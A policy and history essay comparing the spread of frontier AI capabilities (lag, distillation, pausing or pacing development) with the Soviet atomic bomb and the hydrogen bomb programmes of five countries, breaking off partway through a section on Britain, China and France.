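# How dangerous technology spreads: copying, independent research and pauses, from nuclear weapons to frontier AI

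## What a follower needs, and what can be copied

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous technology from the party that first built it to others. The word is used mainly for nuclear weapons, which only the United States had in 1945 and nine states have now. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) more often use the word diffusion. *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Cottier, 2022) uses it to mean an actor acquiring an existing product of AI research, such as a trained model, a dataset or an algorithm.

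In both fields, the practical question is whether others would still develop the technology if the leader stopped, and how fast. It became pressing again in September 2026, when Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asked developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to improve their models more slowly so that work on safety could keep up. The usual reply is that China would carry on at the same speed and take the lead.

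That reply holds only if the follower can make progress without the leader. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese AI companies to a racing cyclist who rides close behind the leader, out of the wind, and keeps pace with much less effort. A rider like that may well slow when the leader does. So the answer depends on how much of a follower's progress comes from its own work.

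### From independent research to a full copy

Independent research means reaching a capability through one's own experiments and theory. Copying means reaching it by using another party's design, outputs, files or equipment. Almost all real programmes combine the two, so it helps to ask where a given programme sits between them.

A follower who has only an existence proof, the knowledge that something can be done, is the closest to doing pure research. Such a follower still has to do all the work, but no longer risks a fortune on something that may be impossible. Dennis notes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013) that this is the one worry of the first bomb-builders that no later builder shares. According to an account in the University of Chicago Magazine, some scientists on the American project argued beforehand that if nobody ever exploded the bomb, even as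 an experiment, other countries might assume the project had failed and never try. The objections were that the secret would leak anyway, that the government had to account for two billion dollars, and that holding the bomb back might cost American lives. After the bomb was used in August 1945, everyone knew that such a weapon could be built, as The Conversation's *How American journalists covered the first use of the atomic bomb* notes.

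The spread of language models like GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, is a better-documented example. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) traced how similar models appeared elsewhere and found that publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped up the process more than any other factor. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power, and seem to have lacked mainly the insight that such a model would be so useful. The study estimates that if OpenAI had kept quiet, another developer would have produced a comparable model or discovered the statistical regularities behind it about six months later. That figure is an informed guess, with a range of one to eighteen months.

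Published papers describe methods that worked, which spares a follower some dead ends. Stolen designs give more detail, such as dimensions, materials or code that the owner meant to keep secret. A follower who buys equipment also gets some of the maker's skill, because it is built into the machine. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a technique for multiplying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands", but later anyone could buy a machine that did the job. Hired experts bring know-how that no document or machine contains, though states seem to hire them less than one might expect. Carrigan's *Learning to build the bomb* (2007) found that successful nuclear programmes almost never recruited foreigners for important work. They sent their own scientists to train in foreign laboratories and then brought them home.

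In a full copy, at the far end of the range, the follower obtains the finished product, either a complete weapon or the weights of an AI model (the file of learned numbers that makes up the model). Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, transfers somewhat less. It can pass on selected skills, but as Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) notes, it cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the follower still needs advanced computing power.

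The order is rough, since a good engineer may help more or less than a crate of drawings, depending on who receives them. Followers also use several routes at once. ChinaTalk calls this mixture in AI "drafting", which covers distillation and theft as well as innocent methods like reading a rival's blog posts or waiting a few months until a training dataset costs a tenth of its original price.

### Four things a follower needs

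Suppose someone wants to open a bakery to rival the best one in town. The recipe is explicit knowledge, the kind people can write down and send, such as drawings, papers, code and data. The baker's feel for when the dough is ready is tacit knowledge, skill that people and teams hold and pass on mainly by working together. Michael Polanyi, the chemist who introduced the idea, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". If the only mill has closed, flour is a bottleneck input, a scarce physical requirement that knowledge does not replace. The bakery also needs an organisation to rent the shop, pay the staff and get the loaves into the oven before dawn every day.

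A spy in a laboratory could steal very little of what a new nuclear state needs. Dennis's list of requirements, which he calls incomplete, includes enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists and chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, computing power, processing plants, money, somewhere to test, and institutions able to run a very large construction project. The list does not explicitly include tacit knowledge, which Dennis adds separately and says analysts seldom discuss.

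Dennis takes a middle position on how much tacit knowledge matters, arguing that a programme without it will fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but probably won't stop. A follower can also partly make up for a shortage of one thing with more of another. Rethink Priorities estimated, very roughly, that an actor with about $2 million to spend on computing in 2022 would have needed the staff and hardware of the top handful of laboratories to replicate GPT-3. With about $10 million, the same actor could have afforded more failed attempts and managed with four people who had two years of relevant experience between them.

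A barrier against one item may do nothing about the others. Secrecy rules protect documents and export controls restrict materials and machines, but neither does much to stop the spread of skill, and governments have sometimes overlooked one of the ways it spreads. Carrigan writes that after the Cold War, the United States and Russia worried so much about weapons scientists leaving Russia that they did little to monitor who was coming in to train, and that by 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites.

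### What a bomb depends on, and what a model depends on

A fission bomb works by bringing together enough fissile material, uranium-235 or plutonium-239, for a chain reaction in which each splitting nucleus causes others to split. Uranium-235 makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium, and separating it takes large industrial plants. Plutonium is made in reactors. Even the United States, which invented the bomb, was short of material. By Dennis's account, after a year of production it had enough uranium-235 for the Hiroshima weapon and would not have had enough for another until January 1946.

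A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Developers produce it with a learning procedure that runs over a vast body of data and adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. The result depends on the data, the algorithms (the methods of learning) and compute (the amount of calculation available, often counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP). Cottier adds talent as a fourth input.

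Compute is AI's closest equivalent to fissile material. Rethink Priorities found that compute was the main obstacle for developers who followed GPT-3, and expertise was the second. Data and ideas were minor obstacles, since data was comparatively cheap and most of the ideas were public. Anthropic also calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models, but it has a stake in this claim, which it makes while urging the United States not to help Chinese competitors catch up.

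The comparison with nuclear weapons fails once someone has a copy. Whoever steals a bomb design still has to build the industry that produces the material for it, whereas a copied weights file works as soon as there are chips to run it. Running a model also costs far less than creating one. Rethink Priorities put the computing cost of developing GPT-3, including failed experiments, at about $49 million. Running BLOOM, a freely downloadable model of similar size, for a full day would have cost about $240 and produced 150 million words of English. Cottier calculates that GPT-3's weights would take up about 350 gigabytes, which is too much for any single chip of the time but would fit on five of the best ones.

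Those are figures for 2022, and systems that reason at length or work for hours on a task need much more computing power to run. Chips also limit how many copies can work at once. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, stresses that a country with more compute can run more AI researchers and experiments in parallel, and can use more AI workers in its economy and armed forces. So a follower with stolen weights and few chips can use the model's capabilities only on a small scale. It also lacks the team and methods that will produce the next model, unless it has obtained those too.

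### Lag, pause and pacing

Lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026), the best Chinese models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. The measured lag depends on whether it is counted from when the leader builds a model or when it releases it. American companies often keep their strongest models in house for months before release, so ChinaTalk would add about two months to the lead. The lag also depends on the follower. DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 within seven months of GPT-3's publication, while the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3, by Meta, took twenty-three months.

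More important for the question of stopping, an observed lag already includes whatever help the follower had. The relation is simple:

lag without copying = observed lag + time saved by copying

ChinaTalk puts China's observed lag in AI at six to seven months and estimates that the lag would be thirteen to fourteen months if China did not follow the United States at all, which would mean that copying saves roughly half a year. The second figure can't be observed, but it is the one that matters. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) also focus on a counterfactual, asking how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which rests on domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training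 environments, espionage and the use of American models.

A pause is a deliberate halt in development by one or more parties, while pacing is a deliberate slowdown. Amodei says that by pacing he does not mean ending training or technical progress. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability, and treats a temporary pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready. Delaying a finished model's public release is neither a pause nor pacing, as ChinaTalk points out, because the developer's capabilities keep growing internally. The delay can still slow a follower, who cannot distil a model that nobody outside the developer can query.

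Amodei argues that the size of a leader's lead limits how long it can slow down. If democracies slow by more than their lead, he says, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (2026), asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. The limit also depends on the follower's speed, which the leader's slowdown could change. AI Futures Project expects a slowdown by American companies to slow China as well, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms to steal.

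People who argue about restraint often mean different things by success. Preventing an invention means that nobody reaches the capability at all, so everyone able to do the research must hold back, or someone must control an input they all need. Preventing copying is a narrower aim. Secrecy and guarded laboratories may keep an existing design from spreading, but a capable rival can still find the same thing independently, which Cottier calls multiple discovery. Delay is a more modest aim than either, and may be worthwhile in itself. Rethink Priorities estimates that the GPT-3 team held back its paper for four months and that DeepMind held back the paper on its rival model for nine, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. It judges that both delays probably slowed the spread significantly, but cannot say by how much. A leader who pauses alone may delay the next invention but cannot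 withdraw what others have already copied.

### Four questions for every case

Nuclear weapons and AI models differ enough that a loose analogy between them can support almost any conclusion. Putting the same questions to each case gives a firmer basis for comparison:

1. What did the follower copy? The answer should name the thing, whether a drawing, a machine, a set of model outputs or only the news that someone had succeeded.
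2. What did it not copy, and so have to find, build or learn for itself?
3. How much time did copying save? This means time saved against what the follower would have needed alone. Nobody can observe that, so any figure rests on a comparison with other programmes, on the judgement of people who took part, or on a model.
4. What did restraint change? A leader's pause, a treaty or an export control may have prevented the capability, delayed it, or altered nothing except who got there first.

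## The first Soviet atomic bomb, 1942 to 1949: a copied design

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Spies had supplied the design, so people often cite this bomb as the plainest case of proliferation by copying. But most of the people who worked on it were digging for ore or putting up buildings, and the physicists in charge had started working on the problem before there was anything to steal.

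### How Moscow learned that a bomb was possible

Nuclear physicists published their work openly until about 1940, and Soviet physicists followed it closely. Two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, calculated how much uranium an explosive chain reaction would need and found that a small amount would do. Germany invaded in June 1941, before they could publish. David Holloway, who wrote a history of the Soviet bomb, says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that they relied on a 1940 article by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham. Peierls and his colleague Otto Frisch built on the same article in the secret memorandum that started the British bomb project, and they reached much the same answer.

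The invasion stopped nearly all of this work. Georgy Flyorov, who had helped to discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits on its own, wanted to resume it but could not persuade his colleagues. Then he noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics. According to a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, he correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to say that the Soviet Union needed one too. Flyorov could infer from the missing papers that the Americans thought a bomb was worth trying, but not that it would work.

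By then Moscow had better evidence, though Flyorov didn't know it. In July 1941 a committee of British physicists, code-named MAUD, had reported that a bomb could be built in a few years. A Soviet agent, almost certainly the British official John Cairncross, passed on the report, which reached Moscow by October. The Soviet government did not act on it for almost a year. The German army was advancing on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that material this good from his British agents might be a trap. On 28 September 1942, after more reports had come in, including some about German research, Stalin signed an order to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible.

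He gave the job to Igor Kurchatov, a physicist of about forty. Kurchatov began with a gram of radium, 20 kilograms of uranium, some metal, two lathes, 30,000 roubles, ten apartments and 500 square metres of floor, according to *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025). In January 1944 his laboratory had 100 people, including support staff.

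### What the spies sent, and how Kurchatov used it

Kurchatov first saw the intelligence in the autumn of 1942. He read the MAUD report and judged that very good physicists had written it, and that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought.

The most valuable material came later from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team who moved in 1944 to Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. Fuchs told Soviet scientists that plutonium atoms split spontaneously at a high rate, and that a plutonium bomb would therefore need implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the metal from all sides. The Soviet scientists had no plutonium to experiment on, so without him they would probably have found this out only after making some. In June 1945 he sent a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the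 Bomb* (1995), he also supplied a sketch of it with its components and important dimensions.

Like Fuchs, the young American physicist Theodore Hall passed on secrets from Los Alamos. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that the historians Klehr and Haynes discovered another spy, Oscar Seborer. It is still unclear what he gave away. An associate told an informant that Seborer had handed over "the formula" for the bomb, which could mean almost anything, and the two historians were waiting for the American government to release its files. The total volume of intelligence was large. In September 1944 Kurchatov wrote to Beria that he had spent the past month on a new batch of 3,000 pages.

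Kurchatov could not tell his scientists where this information came from. He proposed promising lines of research and suggested ideas in seminars, and the others then did the work. Many of them assumed that a second Soviet group was working on the same problems, and Kurchatov gained a great reputation for intuition. Khariton, who ran the weapons laboratory, saw some of the intelligence, but his team still checked everything in Fuchs's description themselves because they could not be sure it was reliable.

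Kurchatov knew from the stolen papers which calculations were worth doing and roughly what results to expect, though Soviet physicists still had to do the calculations themselves. In a 1943 letter to the official who supervised the project, he wrote that the material allowed them "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". He wrote this before Fuchs had reached Los Alamos and before he had seen a bomb design, so he was praising guidance about which routes to take.

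Some of the guidance was public. In August 1945, days after Hiroshima, the American government published an official history of its project by the physicist Henry Smyth, partly to settle what its scientists could now discuss freely. The Smyth Report described the main routes to a bomb but left out the design. The New York Review of Books counts it among the sources that helped Soviet scientists choose between possibilities, and Sonicbomb, a hobbyist site, claims that it showed them which approaches were not worth pursuing. Nobody seems to have separated its effect from that of the secret material, which contained much of the same information, though the report was more practical in one way because Kurchatov could let anyone read it.

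### Why they built a copy

Accounts differ on who decided to copy the American bomb. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, another hobbyist site, Beria insisted on it. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov made the decision themselves because they were under pressure to be quick. The accounts are easy to reconcile, since much of that pressure came from Beria.

Beria, who took charge of the project at the end of 1944, knew no physics. When Kurchatov showed him the first working reactor, he asked how he could be sure it was running. After the 1949 test, he drove to a physicist who had watched an American explosion three years earlier and asked whether this one had looked the same. He trusted his scientists so little that he would naturally have preferred a design that had already worked. The scientists also had reasons to avoid risk. A story circulated that Beria had drawn up a list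 of the punishments each of them would receive if the test failed. The New York Review of Books treats the list as fact. Holloway says nobody has found it and doubts it existed, but thinks the story shows what the scientists feared.

The first Soviet bomb may not have been identical to the American bomb it was modeled on. The Nuclear Weapon Archive calls it an exact copy, while Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* calls it a near copy, with an explosive force of about 22 kilotons. Holloway thinks it was probably not exact, because reproducing every detail of a foreign machine costs more than building one to the same design.

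The next Soviet test, in 1951, used a bomb that weighed half as much as the copy and exploded with about twice the force, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. The site calls it a much improved version of the Nagasaki bomb, while other accounts often present it as the physicists' own design, which they had set aside so that the copy could go first. The designers had so much American material that it may be impossible to separate improvement from independent design. In either case, they were able to design a bomb themselves and copied to save time and reduce the risk.

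### Ore, reactors and plutonium

In August 1945 the Soviet government had done no serious prospecting for uranium and did not know where it would find what it needed. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, was trying to keep uranium out of Soviet hands. That December he claimed that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. American troops had also removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was due to pass to Soviet control.

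They missed some, and a Soviet search party that included Khariton found another hundred tons hidden in a town called Neustadt. Kurchatov reckoned that this alone brought forward the first experimental reactor by a year. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Erzgebirge mountains, in the Soviet zone of Germany, and most of the early programme's uranium came from Eastern Europe. Uranium turns up in many kinds of rock, and a government that wanted it badly enough could find it, though Groves had assumed that the world had little. But Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, notes that the Soviet programme's ore often contained as little as one or two per cent uranium, against 50 per cent or more in the high-grade ore that the Americans had almost to themselves.

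The programme needed more miners because its ore was poor. According to official figures for 1951, it employed over 600,000 people, about half of them in mining or prospecting. More than 200,000 worked in construction, and only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the nuclear plants. Many of the labourers were prisoners.

The reactors needed uranium and graphite of a purity that Soviet industry had never produced in bulk, because impurities absorb the neutrons that keep a chain reaction going. Kurchatov's team assembled and took apart four trial versions of the experimental reactor before the fifth worked on Christmas Day 1946, four years after the first American reactor. A full-size reactor in the Urals followed in June 1948, and a chemical plant to extract its plutonium followed in December. Production ran into problems, and the engineers had to shut down the full-size reactor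 at one point.

Enriching uranium went worse. Spies had sent information on this too, and German specialists came to help, but the plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway says the first Soviet bomb would have been a uranium one if the plants had worked sooner. Kurchatov had promised a bomb for 1947, and Beria had to write to Stalin that they could not meet that date.

### How much time the copying saved

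According to Carnegie Quarterly, Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one. Intelligence would then have saved between a year and a half and a little over three years. Burr (2009), citing Holloway's book, gives the saving as "a year or two". Gordon Dean, chairman of the American Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Kovalchuk and colleagues put the gain from intelligence at about a year, but their estimate is likely to be low because they write from the institute that Kurchatov founded, in a patriotic anniversary article.

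These estimates agree more closely than the evidence justifies, and none of them comes from a calculation. Holloway bases his on how far Soviet physicists had got by 1941 and on the hydrogen bomb, which they later developed independently. Dean knew a good deal about what Fuchs had seen, but in 1950 he could have known little about how the Soviet project had used it.

In Russia the argument has been more about credit than about dates. Khariton and Smirnov (1993), in *The Khariton version*, reject the claim that the intelligence service rather than the physicists was responsible for the first bomb, and suggest that some members of the service had exaggerated their part. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), describes the quarrel as bitter and thinks a larger one lay beneath it, about whether Russia could make advances of its own or had to keep catching up by stealing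 and borrowing from the West. What Khariton and Smirnov say about the physicists' ability is compatible with the view that spying saved them two years.

The plants had made enough plutonium for one bomb by the middle of 1949, and the test followed in August, so the supply of plutonium set the date. Having the dimensions of the American bomb could save time only if Khariton's team would otherwise have finished its own design after the plutonium was ready. That might well have happened if the team had learned only in 1948 that plutonium needed implosion. The rest of the time saved must have come from producing the plutonium sooner. Kovalchuk and colleagues say that Kurchatov's choice of a graphite reactor over a heavy-water reactor brought plutonium production forward by a year. They credit Soviet experiments and surveys of industry for this choice, but Kurchatov also knew that the graphite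 route had worked in America.

Adding one to three years to the observed lag of four gives a lag without copying of roughly five to seven years.

### Why American forecasts were late

American intelligence expected the bomb later than it came. In October 1946 analysts at the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates thought that the Soviet Union would produce one between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest. They repeated this forecast five days before the test and again on 20 September 1949, three weeks after it. By then an American aircraft had already collected fallout from the explosion, and President Truman was about to announce the news.

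Steury attributes the mistake mainly to the analysts' assumptions about uranium supply. They relied on pre-war geological surveys, which showed very little usable ore in the Soviet Union, and they trusted Western export controls to keep out equipment. But a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union, while the United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity had no known use outside the nuclear industry, and the analysts could calculate from the quantity that the Soviets might be producing up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. They dismissed this evidence because they believed that the ore for such a project did not exist.

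Steury also blames the analysts for basing their timetable on the American project, since this ignored what the Soviets gained from spies, publications, German scientists and the knowledge that a bomb would work. The dates only partly support this criticism. The Americans took thirty-one months to get from their first reactor to their first bomb, and the Soviets took thirty-two. In June 1947 the analysts reasoned that if the Soviets had only just started a small reactor and then moved at the American pace, they could have a bomb by January 1950 at the earliest. The reactor had been running since December 1946, so this estimate was about five months late. But the analysts thought a later date was more likely. When the CIA's director told Congress after the test that the error was only "a few months", he was defending the earliest date, while the senators were looking at the most probable one.

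Their range of 1950 to 1953 also happens to include Holloway's estimated dates for when the Soviets would have built a bomb without spies. They did not know how far spies had penetrated the American project, but they had considered espionage in general and judged that the shortage of ore would cancel out whatever the Soviets gained by spying.

### Without an American bomb

Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, assuming that everything else stayed the same, including the American bomb and Stalin's reaction to it. That reaction may have mattered more than the spying. Between 1942 and the summer of 1945, Soviet leaders were well informed about the American project but did not hurry. In September 1944, Kurchatov complained to Beria that the state of the work was "completely unsatisfactory". Holloway estimates that the whole Soviet project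 had about a thousand people or fewer in early 1945.

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee to run the bomb project and made it the state's first priority. He later told Kurchatov to spare no expense. In those two weeks he had seen what the weapon did to a city and that only the United States had it, though he had learned very little physics. In Holloway's view, Stalin feared the bomb itself less than an American monopoly, which would let Washington dictate the terms of the peace.

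The end of the war with Germany also freed people and money, so the programme might have grown anyway. But in May 1945, after the German surrender, Kurchatov and Beria were still planning laboratory work for the following year.

Without an American bomb, then, the Soviet Union would probably not have had its own until well after 1952, because it would have had less to copy and much less reason to hurry. It would probably still have built one eventually. The physicists already knew that a bomb might be feasible, and Stalin was funding rockets, radar and jet engines for another great war, which he expected within twenty or thirty years. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria had asked him for only 400 more staff, and nobody can say when he would have expanded the project to half a million people and a chain of plutonium plants.

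## The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1968: five countries and a rejected proposal to hold back

In the autumn of 1949, a few weeks after the first Soviet atomic test, the American government considered whether to build the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that no country yet had. Its scientific advisers recommended against it, but President Truman overruled them. We therefore can't observe what would have happened if the United States had held back, but Soviet archives and the history of the later programmes give some idea.

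A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear bomb, gets much of its energy from joining light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones. A country needs a working fission bomb before it can build one. American physicists had discussed the idea since the war under the name "the Super", but in 1949 they still did not know how to make it work. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam solved the problem in the spring of 1951 with a two-stage design. Britain, China, France and the Soviet Union all later built two-stage bombs too.

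### The advice of October 1949

The General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons. In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) asked for more fissile material and more atomic weapons for the battlefield, but none of its members would endorse a crash programme on the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb.

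Part of their reasoning was technical. Only a full test could show whether a design would work, and finding a workable one might take many tests. Still, they thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years. They expected the bomb to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing atomic bombs, and thought using it would come close to genocide.

They disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of the eight members present, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the weapon. They doubted that the Soviet Union would have one within a decade. If it did, they argued, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be about as good for retaliation as a Super. They also thought the world would be much better off, at least for the time being, if nobody provided an existence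 proof by showing that such a weapon could work.

Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi signed a separate annex proposing that Truman say publicly that developing the weapon was wrong and invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. The pledge would not need inspectors, because any country that made significant progress would have to test, and other countries could probably detect the test from outside its borders. If a country cheated, the United States would still have its atomic bombs.

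### Why Truman went ahead

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed the decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982. The five members of the Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against developing the hydrogen bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to go ahead, though not with a crash programme. They told Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, and that American restraint would not stop anyone else from developing it.

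Secretary of State Dean Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and Conant but could not understand why they thought the Soviet Union might hold back if the United States did. According to Bundy, neither man ever gave a solid reason. On 31 January 1950, Truman met Acheson and his other two advisers on the question for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. When they nodded, he said the United States had no choice. He announced the decision that day, and in March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

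Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the two options in front of him, but that a better option would have been to offer the Soviet Union a ban on thermonuclear tests, monitored by the methods that had just detected the Soviet atomic explosion. Fermi and Rabi had come close to proposing this, but they did not press the idea, and there is no record that anyone asked them to elaborate. Truman was in a hurry to decide before a public debate began. The Soviet Union had also rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and Oppenheimer warned a colleague that any less strict plan would meet too much resistance inside the American government.

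### The attempt to postpone the first test

The proposal came back in 1952, when the first test was already scheduled. Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war, was serving with Oppenheimer on a panel that advised the State Department on disarmament. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record him suggesting on 6 May that the United States offer not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union gave the same assurance. This would show, without inspections on Soviet territory, whether the Soviets kept their word. Bush stressed that the idea was only an illustration. A State Department official objected that an agreement without inspection would undermine the American position that inspection was essential.

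Over the summer, the panel developed the idea into a formal recommendation. It argued that a successful test would prove to the Soviets that the weapon was possible and give them an urgent reason to match it, and that the debris might reveal something about the design. The panel also thought the United States was far enough ahead in atomic bombs to accept a delay. Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, replied that the Soviets would catch up in the laboratory during a ban and then break it.

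Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at wartime Los Alamos, also asked for a postponement, in a September letter to Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. The historian Alex Wellerstein presents the letter in Restricted Data's *Weekly Document: Bethe Argues Against Mike Test, 1952* (2012). Acheson and the Secretary of Defense dismissed the panel's recommendation in October, and it never reached Truman. The Atomic Energy Commission (1952) reported that the first full-scale thermonuclear experiment succeeded at Eniwetok, a Pacific atoll, at 7.15 a.m. on 1 November. The explosion, code-named Mike, had a force of about ten megatons, several hundred times that of the Nagasaki bomb.

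### Five programmes compared

By the end of 1968, all five countries that had tested a fission bomb had also tested a two-stage one.

| Country | First fission test | First successful two-stage test | Months between | Help or hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | 1 November 1952 | 88 | None from abroad |
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 22 November 1955 | 75 | Spies' reports on early American ideas; American announcements and tests |
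| Britain | 3 October 1952 | 8 November 1957 | 61 | Wartime work at Los Alamos; possibly debris from the Soviet test of 1955 |
| China | 16 October 1964 | 17 June 1967 | 32 | Knowledge that three countries had succeeded; earlier Soviet help with fission |
| France | 13 February 1960 | 24 August 1968 | 102 | Knowledge that others had succeeded; possibly a British hint in 1967 |

Britain had tried a two-stage bomb in May 1957, but it exploded with much less force than its designers wanted.

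The intervals do not measure difficulty very well, because countries started work on the hydrogen bomb at different points. Chinese physicists began theoretical studies around the end of 1960, nearly four years before their country's first fission test, so the 32 months cover only the last part of their effort. France had more examples to follow but took more than three times as long between its two tests, largely because its leaders did not make the hydrogen bomb a priority until the mid-1960s.

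The Soviet Union tested its first two-stage hydrogen bomb three years after the United States did. It had been four years behind with the fission bomb, even though it had a stolen design that time.

### What Fuchs's hydrogen bomb material was worth

Klaus Fuchs, the spy who gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb, also sent them material on the hydrogen bomb. In April 1946 he attended a conference at Los Alamos on the Super, Teller's early design, and in 1948 he passed on what the Americans had thought about it in 1946.

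Holloway describes a 1952 quarrel between Bethe and Teller over how much Fuchs's information had helped the Soviet programme. Bethe told Dean that by 1950 the Americans had found every important point of their early programme to be wrong, so a Soviet programme based on it would fail in the same way. Teller replied that someone could reach the right design by modifying the early ideas. He also worried that Fuchs had given away an idea from the 1946 conference that later became central to the two-stage design.

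The best evidence on this came from German Goncharov, a Russian weapons physicist who used papers from the Presidential Archive in Moscow. According to Holloway's account of his findings, intelligence about American work first got the Soviets interested in the weapon. Soviet physicists worked on their version of the design it described until early 1954, then gave up. Goncharov also found that Fuchs had passed on the idea Teller was worried about, although Fuchs later denied this to the FBI. The Soviets did not see how the idea could be useful, and neither did Teller until 1951.

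Bethe was therefore right about the design, although Teller was right about the leak. The stolen material may have slowed the Soviets down. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that in 1948 Moscow set up two groups to study the hydrogen bomb and showed Fuchs's reports to only one of them. That group, led by Yakov Zeldovich, worked on the American design. Andrei Sakharov, in the other group, came up with a different bomb, which the Soviets tested in August 1953 at about 400 kilotons. It was not a two-stage weapon and its yield could not be increased without limit, but it was nearly twenty times as powerful as the first Soviet atomic bomb. Goncharov confirms that it was an original Soviet design, though it resembled another of Teller's ideas.

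### Whether fallout gave the secret away

A bomb exploded in the open air throws debris into the atmosphere, and another country can collect and analyse it. In an article first published in 1990 and reposted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), two researchers argued that debris from the Mike test might have revealed the principle of the two-stage bomb to the Soviets. They noted that Bush and Oppenheimer had warned of this before the test. They also claimed that the United States gave Britain debris from the 1955 Soviet test, and that Britain learned the key to its own hydrogen bomb from it.

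If the British claim is true, a good laboratory could learn a lot from fallout. But documents that later came out of Russia suggest that the Soviets did not learn much from it. A memo to Georgy Malenkov, who became prime minister after Stalin died in March 1953, said only that they thought Mike had been a thermonuclear test or had a thermonuclear element, and gave no figure for the force of the explosion.

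By the spring of 1954 Soviet aircraft were collecting samples, and after the large American test called Bravo on 1 March, Soviet analysts could tell that the explosion had been thermonuclear. According to Holloway, they did not work out the design from the debris. He cites a secret letter from early November 1955 in which Igor Kurchatov, Yulii Khariton and others asked the Soviet leadership to set a date for their two-stage test. They did not know whether the Americans had found the same principle, but thought it likely because the American explosions had been so large.

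This is good evidence that the idea was their own. The letter's writers had access to intelligence, and they had little reason to feign ignorance to leaders who could see the same reports. The broader account is harder to check, since foreign scholars cannot use the Presidential Archive and Goncharov spent his career at the weapons laboratory whose originality was in question. Sakharov's memoirs also treat the two-stage design, which he calls the "Third Idea", as a Soviet discovery.

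The letter also shows that physicists could learn from the American tests that some design produces an explosion of many megatons, and could then stop spending time on designs that do not. Holloway thinks Bravo probably set off the Soviet discovery. In Goncharov's account, the physicists turned to the new idea in early 1954 because the old design had become hopeless. Bravo and the loss of hope in the old design came within a few months of each other, and perhaps no surviving document can show which mattered more.

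### Whether Britain, China and France also found it themselves

British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war, but the United States largely cut off cooperation in 1946 and resumed it fully only after Britain tested its own hydrogen bomb. Britain therefore knew the early American ideas, as the Soviets did, but had to find the two-stage design later. If the claim about Soviet debris is correct, Britain partly copied that design.

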